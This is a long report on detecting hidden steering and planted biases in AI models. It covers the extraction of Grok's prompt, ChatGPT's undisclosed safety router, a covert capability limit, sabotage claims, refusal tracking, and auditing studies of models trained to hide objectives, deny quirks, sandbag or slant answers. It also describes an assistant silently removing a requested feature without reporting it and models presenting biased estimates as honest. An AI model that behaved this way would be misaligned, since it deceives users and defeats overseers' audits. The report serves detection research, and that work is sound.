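The instruction applied to Grok's web searches, so its effect would have been hard to see in an answer. A reply about misinformation that names other people and cites other sources looks complete. The clue came when a user, according to eWeek, asked Grok who the biggest spreader of disinformation on X was and told it to print all the instructions it followed in finding sources for the answer. The list included the rule about Musk and Trump.

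Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the instruction on X the same day. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone, and said this person came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. Latin Times quotes further posts in which Babuschkin said Musk had played no part, and that xAI leaves its prompts unprotected so users can see what it asks of Grok.

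Users therefore proved that the instruction existed, and its wording leaves little doubt about its aim. But the only evidence about who wanted it is xAI's account, which nobody outside the company could check.

### "White genocide" in a baseball conversation

Users could notice the next change from the answers alone, without reading a prompt. For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok repeatedly brought up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X users who had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics.

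xAI explained itself on the evening of the following day. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that the change had bypassed the company's review process and that xAI promised new checks. xAI also put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, as The Decoder reports. It did not say what had happened to those responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

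Asking the chatbot had worked in February, but in May it gave the wrong answer. When someone asked whether it had been programmed to discuss white genocide, Grok said no, according to eWeek. A printed instruction is more useful than a general denial, which is just more generated text, because other users can try to extract the same wording and the company can confirm or dispute it.

In July 2025, users accused Grok of leaning right after xAI changed its prompt again, this time telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) describes the complaints in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. People who have read an instruction like that may see its effects everywhere. In the ratings that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected for models released by late summer, Americans judged Grok the most left-leaning of all. The complaints and the ratings may be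 compatible, since the raters judged answers to a fixed set of questions and not Grok's replies on X. A leaked or published prompt is evidence of what a company wanted, but it doesn't show how far the answers moved.

### ChatGPT's substitute model

In September 2025, paying ChatGPT users complained that the assistant was answering with a different model from the one they had picked. One subscriber wrote on OpenAI's forum that, after a while in a conversation with GPT-4o, the answers became basic and ignored instructions, and the assistant would no longer comment on the subscriber's appearance in a photo (*GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*). Others noticed the switch when a conversation turned to emotional or legally sensitive subjects, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

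A change of tone is weak evidence, since the same model can be warm in one reply and stiff in the next. Technical data later gave firmer evidence that ChatGPT was redirecting messages to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user's investigation, dates this discovery to a post on X on 27 September.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day and confirmed that OpenAI was testing a "safety routing system" that could move sensitive and emotional conversations to GPT-5 or a reasoning model (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the switch was temporary and applied to single messages. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, he said, but that is little help to users who have no reason to ask.

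Early in September, OpenAI had announced a similar system for moments of "acute distress", but The Decoder points out that the one Turley described covered any sensitive or emotional conversation. Someone who had read the announcement would not have expected a switch during an ordinary sad conversation. The switch was meant to protect users, and many might have accepted it if the screen had shown it. Turley's account also doesn't quite fit the subscriber's complaint that the weaker model stayed for the rest of the conversation. That may have been a fault, or each new message may have triggered the switch again.

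### Weakened answers in Claude Fable 5

The best documented case of 2026 is unusual because the company itself described the steering in writing. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a system card, a technical document about the model's abilities and risks. A paragraph on page 13 of 319 described a restriction on requests for help with building advanced language models, such as designing AI chips or training infrastructure. Fable would still answer those requests, but less well, and the restriction would "not be visible to the user".

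Willison (2026) quotes the original paragraph, which Anthropic has since replaced. It listed three possible methods: altering the prompt before it reached the model, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than one in 1,000 organisations. For risky requests about biology or cybersecurity, by contrast, Fable openly switched the user to a weaker model.

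Researchers and developers were furious within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. The next day, Anthropic said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the restriction visible. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records its replacement on 11 June.

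Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, shows why a developer might prefer to hide a safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way round it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. A hidden one can be narrower and go into use sooner. This makes sense as security, because someone who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened won't reword the question. But a student who triggers the safeguard by accident won't know either, and may build on the bad answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model never to present a deliberately worse answer as its best, but this safeguard would have had that effect.

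Whether the restriction was undisclosed is debatable, since anyone could read the system card. But users can't tell from a general statement in a technical document which answers to distrust. More important for detection, the outcry started with the paragraph in the system card, and neither Goldman nor Willison mentions anyone who had noticed a weakened answer. The hidden version lasted only about two days, so this is a weak test of whether users can detect such a restriction, but without the paragraph it might have gone unnoticed for far longer.

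### Accusations of sabotage

Five months later, many users were sure that Anthropic was doing it again. On 24 November 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models try to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage", and others soon agreed. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes one developer's evidence. He compared a model trained for 24,000 steps under Claude's supervision with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. He also had Gemini examine his other projects, and it reported "active decisions" to slow down his tools.

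Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anything or was degrading answers about AI research as it served them. He said Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. The company had disclosed this in the launch announcement, which put the model at about the level of the older Opus 5.5 in areas such as optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. A user who found Fable 5.2 disappointing at such work could therefore have noticed a real weakness that Anthropic had already disclosed.

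Arbus attributed some of the other complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude too rigidly follows rules it makes for itself during long tasks. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, gives a possible example. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, wanted his product to take account of users' racial preferences. According to the log he published, Claude seemingly agreed to add the feature, then removed it without reporting the removal. If the log is accurate, Kozloski noticed an undisclosed refusal and correctly identified what was missing, but this doesn't show that anyone at Anthropic had ordered the refusal.

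Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, explains why the claims remain unproven. The accusers had posted screenshots and anecdotes, but no complete records or repeatable experiments. Companies now build models to act on their own initiative, so during a long task they make many decisions that nobody asked for. When Breunig ran experiments with Claude, it changed several variables between runs after an offhand remark, without telling him. He had similar trouble with OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese model GLM, and explicit instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed it. Breunig also observes that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for a good decision, so a confession from the model doesn't help prove the claims.

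The suspicion was still reasonable, because Anthropic had described such a hidden restriction in June. Testing it would mean giving Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same research tasks many times and having the results graded by people who didn't know which model had produced them. If Fable did clearly worse than the level Anthropic had announced, Anthropic would need to explain why. Comparing one training run under Claude with one under Gemini can't show this, because two runs under the same model can also turn out very differently.

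### What gave the changes away

Grok's replies about South Africa were so irrelevant that users could see a problem without special knowledge. The replies were also public on X, so strangers could compare them. The February instruction had a subtler effect, but Grok's output included its exact wording. A vague impression that ChatGPT had become colder turned into a solid finding once someone spotted the substitute model's name in the data. For Fable 5, the evidence was a published document.

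Text written by someone at the company, whether a prompt, a model's name or a paragraph in a system card, settled every case except the baseball replies. Such text is also much better evidence of intent than an odd answer. In November 2026 the accusers had only the answers, and the dispute was not resolved.

Users could also compare new replies with the ones they remembered. Someone who has talked to GPT-4o every evening for months knows how it usually replies, so they can notice a change even without seeing an unsteered answer, which users normally can't. But this doesn't help them notice a restriction that was there on the first day, because they think of it as normal.

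### How many users it takes

Even if each user is unlikely to expose a change, a large crowd might still do it. Let q be the chance that one affected user notices the change and publishes usable evidence, and let n be the number of affected users. If they act independently, the chance that all of them miss it or keep quiet is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one exposes it is

1 − (1 − q)^n

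In the experiment by Barrit and colleagues, about 1% of the physicians misled by a hostile assistant suspected systematic steering. If one in 100 people who suspected steering published good evidence of it, the chance q that any one affected user exposes it would be 0.0001. The chance of exposure would then be about 10% with 1,000 affected users, 63% with 10,000 and 95% with 30,000. Popular assistants have many millions of users, so on this calculation almost any steering would soon be exposed.

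The calculation is too optimistic because it treats q as the same for every kind of steering. Suppose that half of all hidden changes are crude enough for two users in 10,000 to expose them, and the other half are too subtle for anyone to notice. The average q is still 0.0001, so with 100,000 users the formula gives a 99.995% chance of exposure. The real chance is 50%, and adding users will not raise it. Such shared blind spots are likely when an answer omits something few people know, because readers who have never heard of an event will not notice that it is missing.

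Targeting makes n smaller. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic. If a company with ten million users steered the same percentage of them, n would be 3,000 and the chance of exposure would fall to 26%. Fable's affected users were AI developers, who would probably recognise a poor answer about their own work more often than most people would. Steering tailored to each person would be even harder to expose, because no two users would receive the same slant. Users who compared screenshots would see different answers, but answers also differ by chance or because the assistant remembers earlier conversations.

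A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT on web/browser routes to GPT-4o-mini regardless of model chosen*, shows how little one person can establish alone. The user reported that ChatGPT kept silently switching to a smaller model, and reproduced the problem in different browsers and guest profiles. Even after more checking than most people would do, the user couldn't tell whether the cause was the account, an experiment on a random group of customers or something else.

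### True reports among false ones

The formula also doesn't measure whether anyone will believe the person who is right. If a service has a million users and 30,000 of them receive steered answers, a q of 0.0001 means that three of them will publish good evidence on average. If one in 1,000 of the other 970,000 users wrongly accuses the company of something, there will also be 970 false reports. There is a 95% chance that at least one user publishes good evidence, but on average only three of the 973 reports will be true.

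Users regularly complain that AI models have got worse. *'Gotten Lazy'* (2026), from The AI Downside, a blog that collects AI's failings, lists complaints found on Reddit in one week of August 2026. Users said that Perplexity had become lazy, that some providers had weakened DeepSeek and that Claude had turned terse. Any of these could be true. Earlier in the year, developers had complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was getting worse, and Goldman reports that the company had quietly changed it. But people also start noticing a new model's faults as they get used to it, and a list of posts doesn't show whether the model changed or users just noticed more faults.

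How easily others can check a report therefore matters more than how many reports there are. In February 2025, a single screenshot was enough because anyone could ask Grok to print its instructions. Checking whether Claude had spoiled a training run could take days of expensive computing, and hundreds of people could agree with the accusation without adding any evidence. Many had also read the first complaint before looking for problems, so their reports weren't independent.

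A sudden rise in complaints can still reveal a change that affects everyone. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes a late-August update to Google's Gemini app whose release notes mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users then reported that Gemini refused harmless creative writing and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The app's average rating in Google's store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. A drop that large suggests that something had changed, but it doesn't show what or why. The drop also depended on users being annoyed. A hidden slant might not change the rating at all, given that Sabour and colleagues' participants found an adviser with a hidden aim almost as helpful as an honest one.

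### A fixed test every two weeks

AI Watchman, the monitoring system that Dai and colleagues built, avoids several of these problems because it doesn't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. Every two weeks it prompts models to repeat the same Wikipedia articles and records the refusals. The articles cover 421 topics, of which 401 come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and the other 20 are heavily censored on the Chinese internet.

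The table shows what they found in the summer of 2025. The last column gives the share of articles that a model refused in some rounds but not in others.

| Model | Refused, all topics | Refused, topics censored in China | Refused only sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

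DeepSeek refused nearly the same articles every time, so a new refusal from it would suggest that the model had changed. OpenAI's models were much less consistent. The articles that GPT-4.1 refused in some rounds but not others outnumbered those it refused in an average round, so one new refusal from it could easily be chance.

The rates count only open refusals and error messages, which the software recognises from a list of phrases such as "I can't repeat". They leave out quiet refusals, such as a neutral summary, a truncated article or an offer to direct the user to authoritative sources. Dai and colleagues studied these separately and tried to detect them automatically, but had to read hundreds of candidates by hand and decided not to add this step to the regular tests.

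This omission affects the comparison between OpenAI's two models. GPT-5's refusal rate is less than a third of GPT-4.1's, which fits OpenAI's announcement that the newer model would refuse less. But OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to give a safe partial answer where older models would have declined. Some of the drop may therefore come from partial answers replacing open refusals, which would make it harder for users to notice that something was withheld.

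### Sudden refusals about Israel and abortion

AI Watchman detected two changes in refusal rates that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while its rates on related topics hardly changed. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards.

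These percentages are based on very few articles. The researchers collected at most ten for each topic, so the rise on Israel amounts to about four articles. GPT-5's 20% on abortion was two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". AI Watchman also tracks 52 categories across several models, so a few of the lines on its chart will jump by chance.

Dai and colleagues checked this for abortion by asking GPT-4.1 for the article "Abortion" another 100 times. It refused openly 88 times and quietly the other 12. It also refused "History of abortion" every time but never refused an unrelated article, "Skilled worker", so the refusals were not random. The researchers had no such series from before the jump, but if GPT-4.1 had always refused "Abortion" openly 88% of the time, the chance of seeing no open refusal in two consecutive earlier rounds would have been about 1.4%. A real change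 is a much more likely explanation. They report no repeats for Israel, so the evidence there is weaker.

The repeats also showed that the regular tests can miss refusals. GPT-4.1 refused "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 attempts, but AI Watchman, which requests each article once per round, had never recorded a refusal of it. Weekly tests of DeepSeek and the two OpenAI models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, and repeating every request 100 times would raise that above a million dollars. Repeating only the articles that look suspicious, as Dai and colleagues did, is cheaper.

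### What the timing can't show

On 3 September 2025 the Texas legislature passed a bill that lets people sue anyone who distributes abortion medication by mail. GPT-5 began refusing the two articles at almost the same time. Dai and colleagues mention the coincidence but rightly call any connection speculation. Abortion or Israel is in the news nearly every week, so a jump in refusals at almost any time would have coincided with a related story. An update meant to stop GPT-5 from giving out medical dosages could also have caused the refusals, one of which objected to "detailed medical instructions or dosages". OpenAI may have had legal, medical or political motives, or the change may have been an unintended side effect.

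GPT-5 did not become stricter about Israel when GPT-4.1 did, which is some evidence against a single new company-wide rule. OpenAI could still have changed one model, and Dai and colleagues suggest that it may test policies that way.

The effect of a refusal on ordinary users is also uncertain, because few people ask a chatbot to recite Wikipedia. A model that won't repeat the Wikipedia article "Medical abortion" might still answer a question about how the medication works. The test is good at showing that a model has begun to treat a subject differently, but less good at showing what people can no longer find out.

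### The model and the app

Dai and colleagues sent their requests through an API, which lets other software use a model directly. The ChatGPT app has further layers, so they approximated it by combining the GPT models with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that labels harmful text. The filter flagged 2.4% of the articles, mostly for violence. One was a biography of Joe Biden that mentions the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. The researchers had to infer from earlier studies how ChatGPT uses the filter, and their version lacks a system prompt, memory and web search.

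In September 2025, while AI Watchman was testing GPT-5 through the API, ChatGPT's safety router was moving some conversations to another model. The API had no such router, so a test that requested a particular model directly would not have shown this. The May change to Grok was in the prompt of its account on X, so testing xAI's model through an API would probably have missed that too. The change lasted a few hours, whereas one round of AI Watchman takes about ten days, and software that searches for refusals would not have flagged a reply about baseball that changed the subject to South Africa.

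An auditor can test the app itself with a program that types questions into the page, as Ablove and colleagues did with Chinese chat services. This is slower, and the app may treat a new test account differently from one with two years of conversations. If volunteers asked the app a fixed set of questions and sent in the answers they got, the results would be closer to what people really see and would give a crowd of users the dated record it usually lacks.

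### Cases that nobody finds

The speed of these discoveries does not show that users generally catch steering quickly, because the known cases include only changes that someone exposed. xAI reversed the February instruction on the day that users exposed it, but the list of known cases would look the same whether users had caught every hidden change since 2025 or one in 50.

Two cases that came to light in other ways suggest what such a list leaves out. Perplexity's paying customers received censored answers from its compressed model until outside researchers ran a program that searched for forbidden topics. Anthropic's hidden safeguard became public because Anthropic described it. There is no sign in either case that users had noticed from the answers. Two cases are far too few to estimate the share of hidden changes that users catch, and both involved restrictions that most customers would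 never have run into. Measuring that share requires making hidden changes on purpose and counting how many users notice.

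## Auditors searching for biases planted in a model

Researchers can train a hidden bias into a model and then ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know what the bias is, they can count how often the auditors succeed. Most of these studies use specialists or AI agents as auditors, so they measure what a determined search can find rather than what a customer would notice.

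### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a model with a hidden objective and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. Companies often train assistants using a reward model, a separate model that scores answers as a human rater might. Anthropic had trained this assistant to exploit 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and to hide that it was doing this. The assistant therefore wrote answers to score well instead of to help the user.

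*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) recounts that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The fourth could only prompt the model through an API. This difference in access is the most obvious explanation, but a single failure doesn't prove it, because the teams also had different members and methods.

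In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried an automated method on a reconstruction of the same model. They built an add-on that gets models to describe their own planted behaviours when asked. With the add-on, the model's answers revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game later in 2025. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and another tried to identify them. Shenoy and colleagues report that none of ten detection methods did this reliably.

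A human team can play such an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers now mostly use AI agents as auditors when they want to compare many methods on many models.

### A benchmark of 56 models

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Several resemble political or commercial steering, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, self-promotion, and scepticism about AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up.

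Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained the model to deny the behaviour, using one of two methods. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

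| Auditor's tools | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" of the model's internal activity | 22.3% |
| Chat and batches of replies whose opening words the auditor's software wrote | 51.6% |
| Chat and batches of user messages written by the model itself | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

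The top score depends a lot on how Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models. Text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models trained on documents, since a model trained on thousands of reports about its own quirk may simply produce another one. The hardest group to audit was trained on example conversations and then given the more effective kind of denial training. In that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that wanted to slant its assistant would probably reward slanted answers rather than train it on documents about them, so the hardest group is likely the better guide to real cases.

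Success also varied between behaviours. With chat alone, the auditor found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. But in one group of models, it found the slant against AI regulation in only one of 16 audits, presumably because it seldom asked about specific laws. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable concepts raised this to eight of 16, because concepts related to AI governance kept appearing and gave the auditor a topic to ask about. An auditor using batches of replies with prewritten openings found the slant in 15 of 16 audits, without seeing the model's internals.

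Later tools have raised the scores. Shenoy and colleagues reached 59% with their add-on and report 53% for the next best tool. That comparison seems to predate a correction to the benchmark, after which the best of the original tools scores 58.0%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) improved the honesty steering that had made the original auditor worse. On the models trained on documents, which are the easier half of the benchmark, an auditor with the improved steering found between 83% and 91% of the planted behaviours, compared with 42% to 44% without steering.

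### Owls and Fanta

In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted much simpler biases, preferences for owls and for Fanta, without leaving a trace in the training text. They instructed one copy of a small Llama model to always name Fanta as its favourite soda. They then trained a second copy, which lacked this instruction, to match the first copy's next-word probabilities when completing number sequences such as 3, 6, 9. The second copy acquired the preference even though the training text contained only numbers.

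The researchers stopped the training while the bias was still well hidden. At that point the model named Fanta in half of its answers to questions about soft drinks, but hardly ever mentioned it elsewhere.

The auditor was Petri, an open auditing agent that also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. Petri was told that the model had a hidden preference, but not what it was. It asked short questions such as "Name something you like", cleared the conversation after each one and looked for repeated answers. Talaei and colleagues ran 30 sessions per model and counted a session as a success only if Petri ended it by naming the planted preference. Petri found the owl in 37% of sessions and Fanta in 33%.

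To raise those rates, they copied the difference between the suspect model and its original version into a small component, in five steps:

1. Take the base model, meaning the version from before the suspected training, and freeze it so that its own weights cannot change.
2. Attach a small trainable component called a cartridge. It acts like 16 extra words in front of every prompt, except that training can give it values that no real words would produce.
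3. Run 5,000 ordinary instructions on unrelated subjects through both the suspect model and the base model with its cartridge.
4. Adjust the cartridge until the base model's probabilities for each next word come as close as possible to the suspect's.
5. Let the auditor question the base model with its cartridge instead of the suspect.

Step 4 minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

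divergence = sum over all possible next words of P × log(P ÷ Q)

Here P is the probability the suspect model gives a word, and Q is the probability the base model with the cartridge gives it. If P and Q are equal for every word, the divergence is zero.

| Auditor | Owl, before | Owl, after | Fanta, before | Fanta, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 37% | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| AuditBench's agent | 13% | 30% | 17% | 67% |

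The method works because the cartridge is too small to copy everything. Training changes a model in many scattered ways, but a planted preference pushes consistently towards the same few words. When Talaei and colleagues broke the total change for the owl model into separate patterns, the eight strongest contained 86% of the push towards owl-related words but only 51% of the total change. A small cartridge picks up the consistent push but not the scattered changes that normally keep the preference out of unrelated answers, so the copy mentions Fanta where the suspect model would not.

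Larger components did worse. A full copy of the model named Fanta in 74% of its answers about soft drinks, but Petri found the preference in only 47% of sessions because the copy had also learned to hide it. Of the five cartridge sizes tested, from 4 to 64 words, 16 words worked best.

One reason for caution is that the cartridge closely resembles the way the researchers planted the bias. A model converts an instruction in its prompt into stored numbers that affect its answers, and a cartridge consists of the same kind of numbers. Training a cartridge may therefore amount to reconstructing the original instruction. The method still helped in several variations of the test. Petri succeeded in 93% of sessions after the owl model was trained further on mathematics, and in all sessions when the planted instruction had described the owl or the drink without naming it. In a second model family,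 success rose from 12% to 40% for the owl and from 8% to 47% for Fanta. But the researchers planted all these biases by the same general method, and they acknowledge that other methods may spread a bias too widely for a cartridge to pick up.

### False alarms

Petri also reported a bias that nobody had planted. In about a quarter of the 30 sessions, or seven or eight, it concluded that the model favoured nuclear energy. It found the planted preferences in 11 and ten sessions. Before distillation, then, an auditor who didn't know the answer could hardly have told a planted preference from the invented one.

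This is why Talaei and colleagues reject the rule of flagging a model if any session reports a bias. With a 25% chance per session, at least one of 30 sessions would report a bias towards nuclear energy 99.98% of the time. After distillation, Fanta came up in all 30 sessions, which seems unlikely to be chance. However, they do not report results from running the whole procedure on a model with harmless extra training. The cartridge would then amplify whatever that training had changed most, and an auditor might mistake that change for a planted bias.

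AuditBench has no false-alarm rate either, because all its models have a planted behaviour. The auditor must make ten guesses, so it can never answer that it found nothing, and even a successful audit may include nine wrong guesses. A score of 58% is useful for comparing tools, but it gives little indication of how far to trust an accusation against a model that may have no planted behaviour.

Researchers who have looked for false alarms have found many. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their add-on often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have, especially when it is attached to the unmodified base model. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the add-on on seven planted behaviours. Its rate of correct reports ranged from 0% to 100%, and where it failed, over 95% of its reports described the wrong behaviour. Their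 own method, which also needs the model's training data, detected all seven and roughly halved the share of invented reports.

The sandbagging models from the British game allow a rough estimate of d′. With Shenoy and colleagues' add-on, 33.0% of these models' responses reported some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of responses from models with other planted behaviours.

d′ = z(0.330) − z(0.158) ≈ −0.44 − (−1.00) ≈ 0.6

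That is about as poor as the shoppers' detection in the bookshop. It is still progress, because ten earlier methods had failed to catch these models, but the result covers only two models.

Results are much easier to interpret with a clean model for comparison. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, letting only a small share of the trainable parameters change. They reason that a model with a hidden tendency needs less training to show it openly, so they train a clean model the same way and compare the two. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from a clean one, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviours. For the model biased against AI regulation, for instance, the examples called for releasing powerful AI quickly.

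Kane and colleagues picked those seven partly because their behaviours were clearly visible, which made the test easier. Their method also requires the auditor to suspect the right behaviour, so it gives no starting point to an auditor who has only a vague worry that an assistant favours someone.

### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

The largest paired-prompt studies look for biases that were mostly not planted. Nobody has a list of the true biases in a commercial model, so these studies can't measure what share of them they find, but they can set a limit on false alarms in advance.

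Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that looks for features that affect a model's decisions but don't appear in its stated reasons. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on job applications, loans and university admissions. The program shows another model 30 of the applications and asks it which features might matter. For each suggested feature, the program writes two versions of an application, one with the feature and one without, and has the tested model decide on both. If the decision changes, the program checks whether the tested model's reasoning cited the feature. It discards any feature cited in more than 30% of those cases.

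The remaining question is whether the decisions change more often in one direction than in the other. If b decisions change in favour of a feature and c against it, McNemar's test uses

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 92 applications. The reported significance level implies that roughly 350 decisions differed between the two versions of an application, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. A single pair of applications could not have established the bias, because more than a third of the changes went against the minority religion. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one of them, it treated the same ratio of debt to income as a serious problem in one version and as acceptable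 in the other.

In the hiring test, five of the seven models favoured women by 2.8 to 5.1 points, usually without stating this preference. Five also favoured applicants whose details suggested they were Black, by similar amounts. One model, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish speakers. No applicant could have noticed effects of this size, because each would see only one decision.

To limit false alarms, the program divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of features it tests. If it tests 100 features, each has to pass at 0.05%, which keeps the chance of any false finding in a run below about 5%. This guarantee covers only chance, so it fails if the two versions differ in some other way, and the software sometimes wrote odd versions, such as one with an applicant called Miguel Garcia who had a Hindu affiliation. Arcuschin and colleagues also report that a third of the biases they found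 have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the smaller ones need confirmation.

### A model's preference for its own maker

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used paired prompts to test whether a model's apparent values affect answers that should be neutral. In one test, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that an estimate on one side of a threshold will trigger a donation to a good cause, and one on the other side a donation to a bad cause. The researchers then swap the sides. Most of the models shifted their estimates towards the side that funded the good cause, although the swap should not change an honest estimate.

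A published example from Claude Opus 4.6 shows how this can happen. An estimate below the threshold of 40 million would help the good cause. In the summary of the model's reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, alongside repeated claims that it was honest. Each revision had a plausible reason, such as fewer spots per animal. In Qwen's reasoning, by contrast, the aim of helping the good cause was explicit.

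In other tests, which come closer to a commercial slant, a user thinking of investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest, but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the number. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

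In another test, coding agents graded texts that all came from the same model but were labelled with different model names. Claude Code gave higher marks to texts labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two data sets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

These results are not a ranking of the companies, because Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models and so were more likely to find faults in those models. They also don't show that Anthropic wanted its models to talk up its shares, since a model may pick up a preference for its maker from training meant to teach something else.

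For the models that keep their full reasoning private, the researchers had to rely mostly on summaries, though they also checked some of Claude's full reasoning. Stated reasoning is therefore unreliable evidence in American models too, and not only when it is empty, as DeepSeek's sometimes was.

### What each level of access adds

| Access | What an auditor can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
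| Chat only | Ask questions, swap names and compare answers by hand | Small biases disappear among random differences |
| API | Run thousands of paired prompts | The app may have instructions and filters that the API lacks |
| Output probabilities | Find shifts too small to change the wording | Most methods need the unsteered base model as well |
| Weights | Read or alter the model's internal activity, or retrain it | The results are noisy and hard to interpret |
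| Training data | See what the company taught the model | The data may look harmless |

Compared with chat, an API mainly lets an auditor run more tests, such as swapping a name in 2,500 questions instead of the ten a person might do by hand. Some APIs also let an auditor write the start of the model's reply or have the model continue plain text, and these methods produced the best original scores on AuditBench.

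A model's probabilities can reveal a preference that has not yet changed its words. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's probabilities before and after extra training, and reports better results on hidden objectives than an earlier method that compared internal activity. Distill to Detect needs the suspect model's probabilities and the base model's weights, but not the suspect model's own weights. Outsiders can't use it to audit ChatGPT or Claude, because their makers don't publish the base models' weights. It suits a company that buys a modified version of an open model and wants to know what the supplier changed.

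Access to a model's weights does not consistently help auditors. On AuditBench, tools that used the weights often did worse than plain prompting. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that having a language model compare two models' answers worked about as well as comparing their internal features. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which looks for the tasks on which someone has tampered with a model, output probabilities alone beat two measures based on the models' internals. Other measures of internal activity ranked the right task in the top three for all 108 tampered models, but only when the auditor also had a clean model trained on the same task. Harmless training could also push a task to the top of the ranking.

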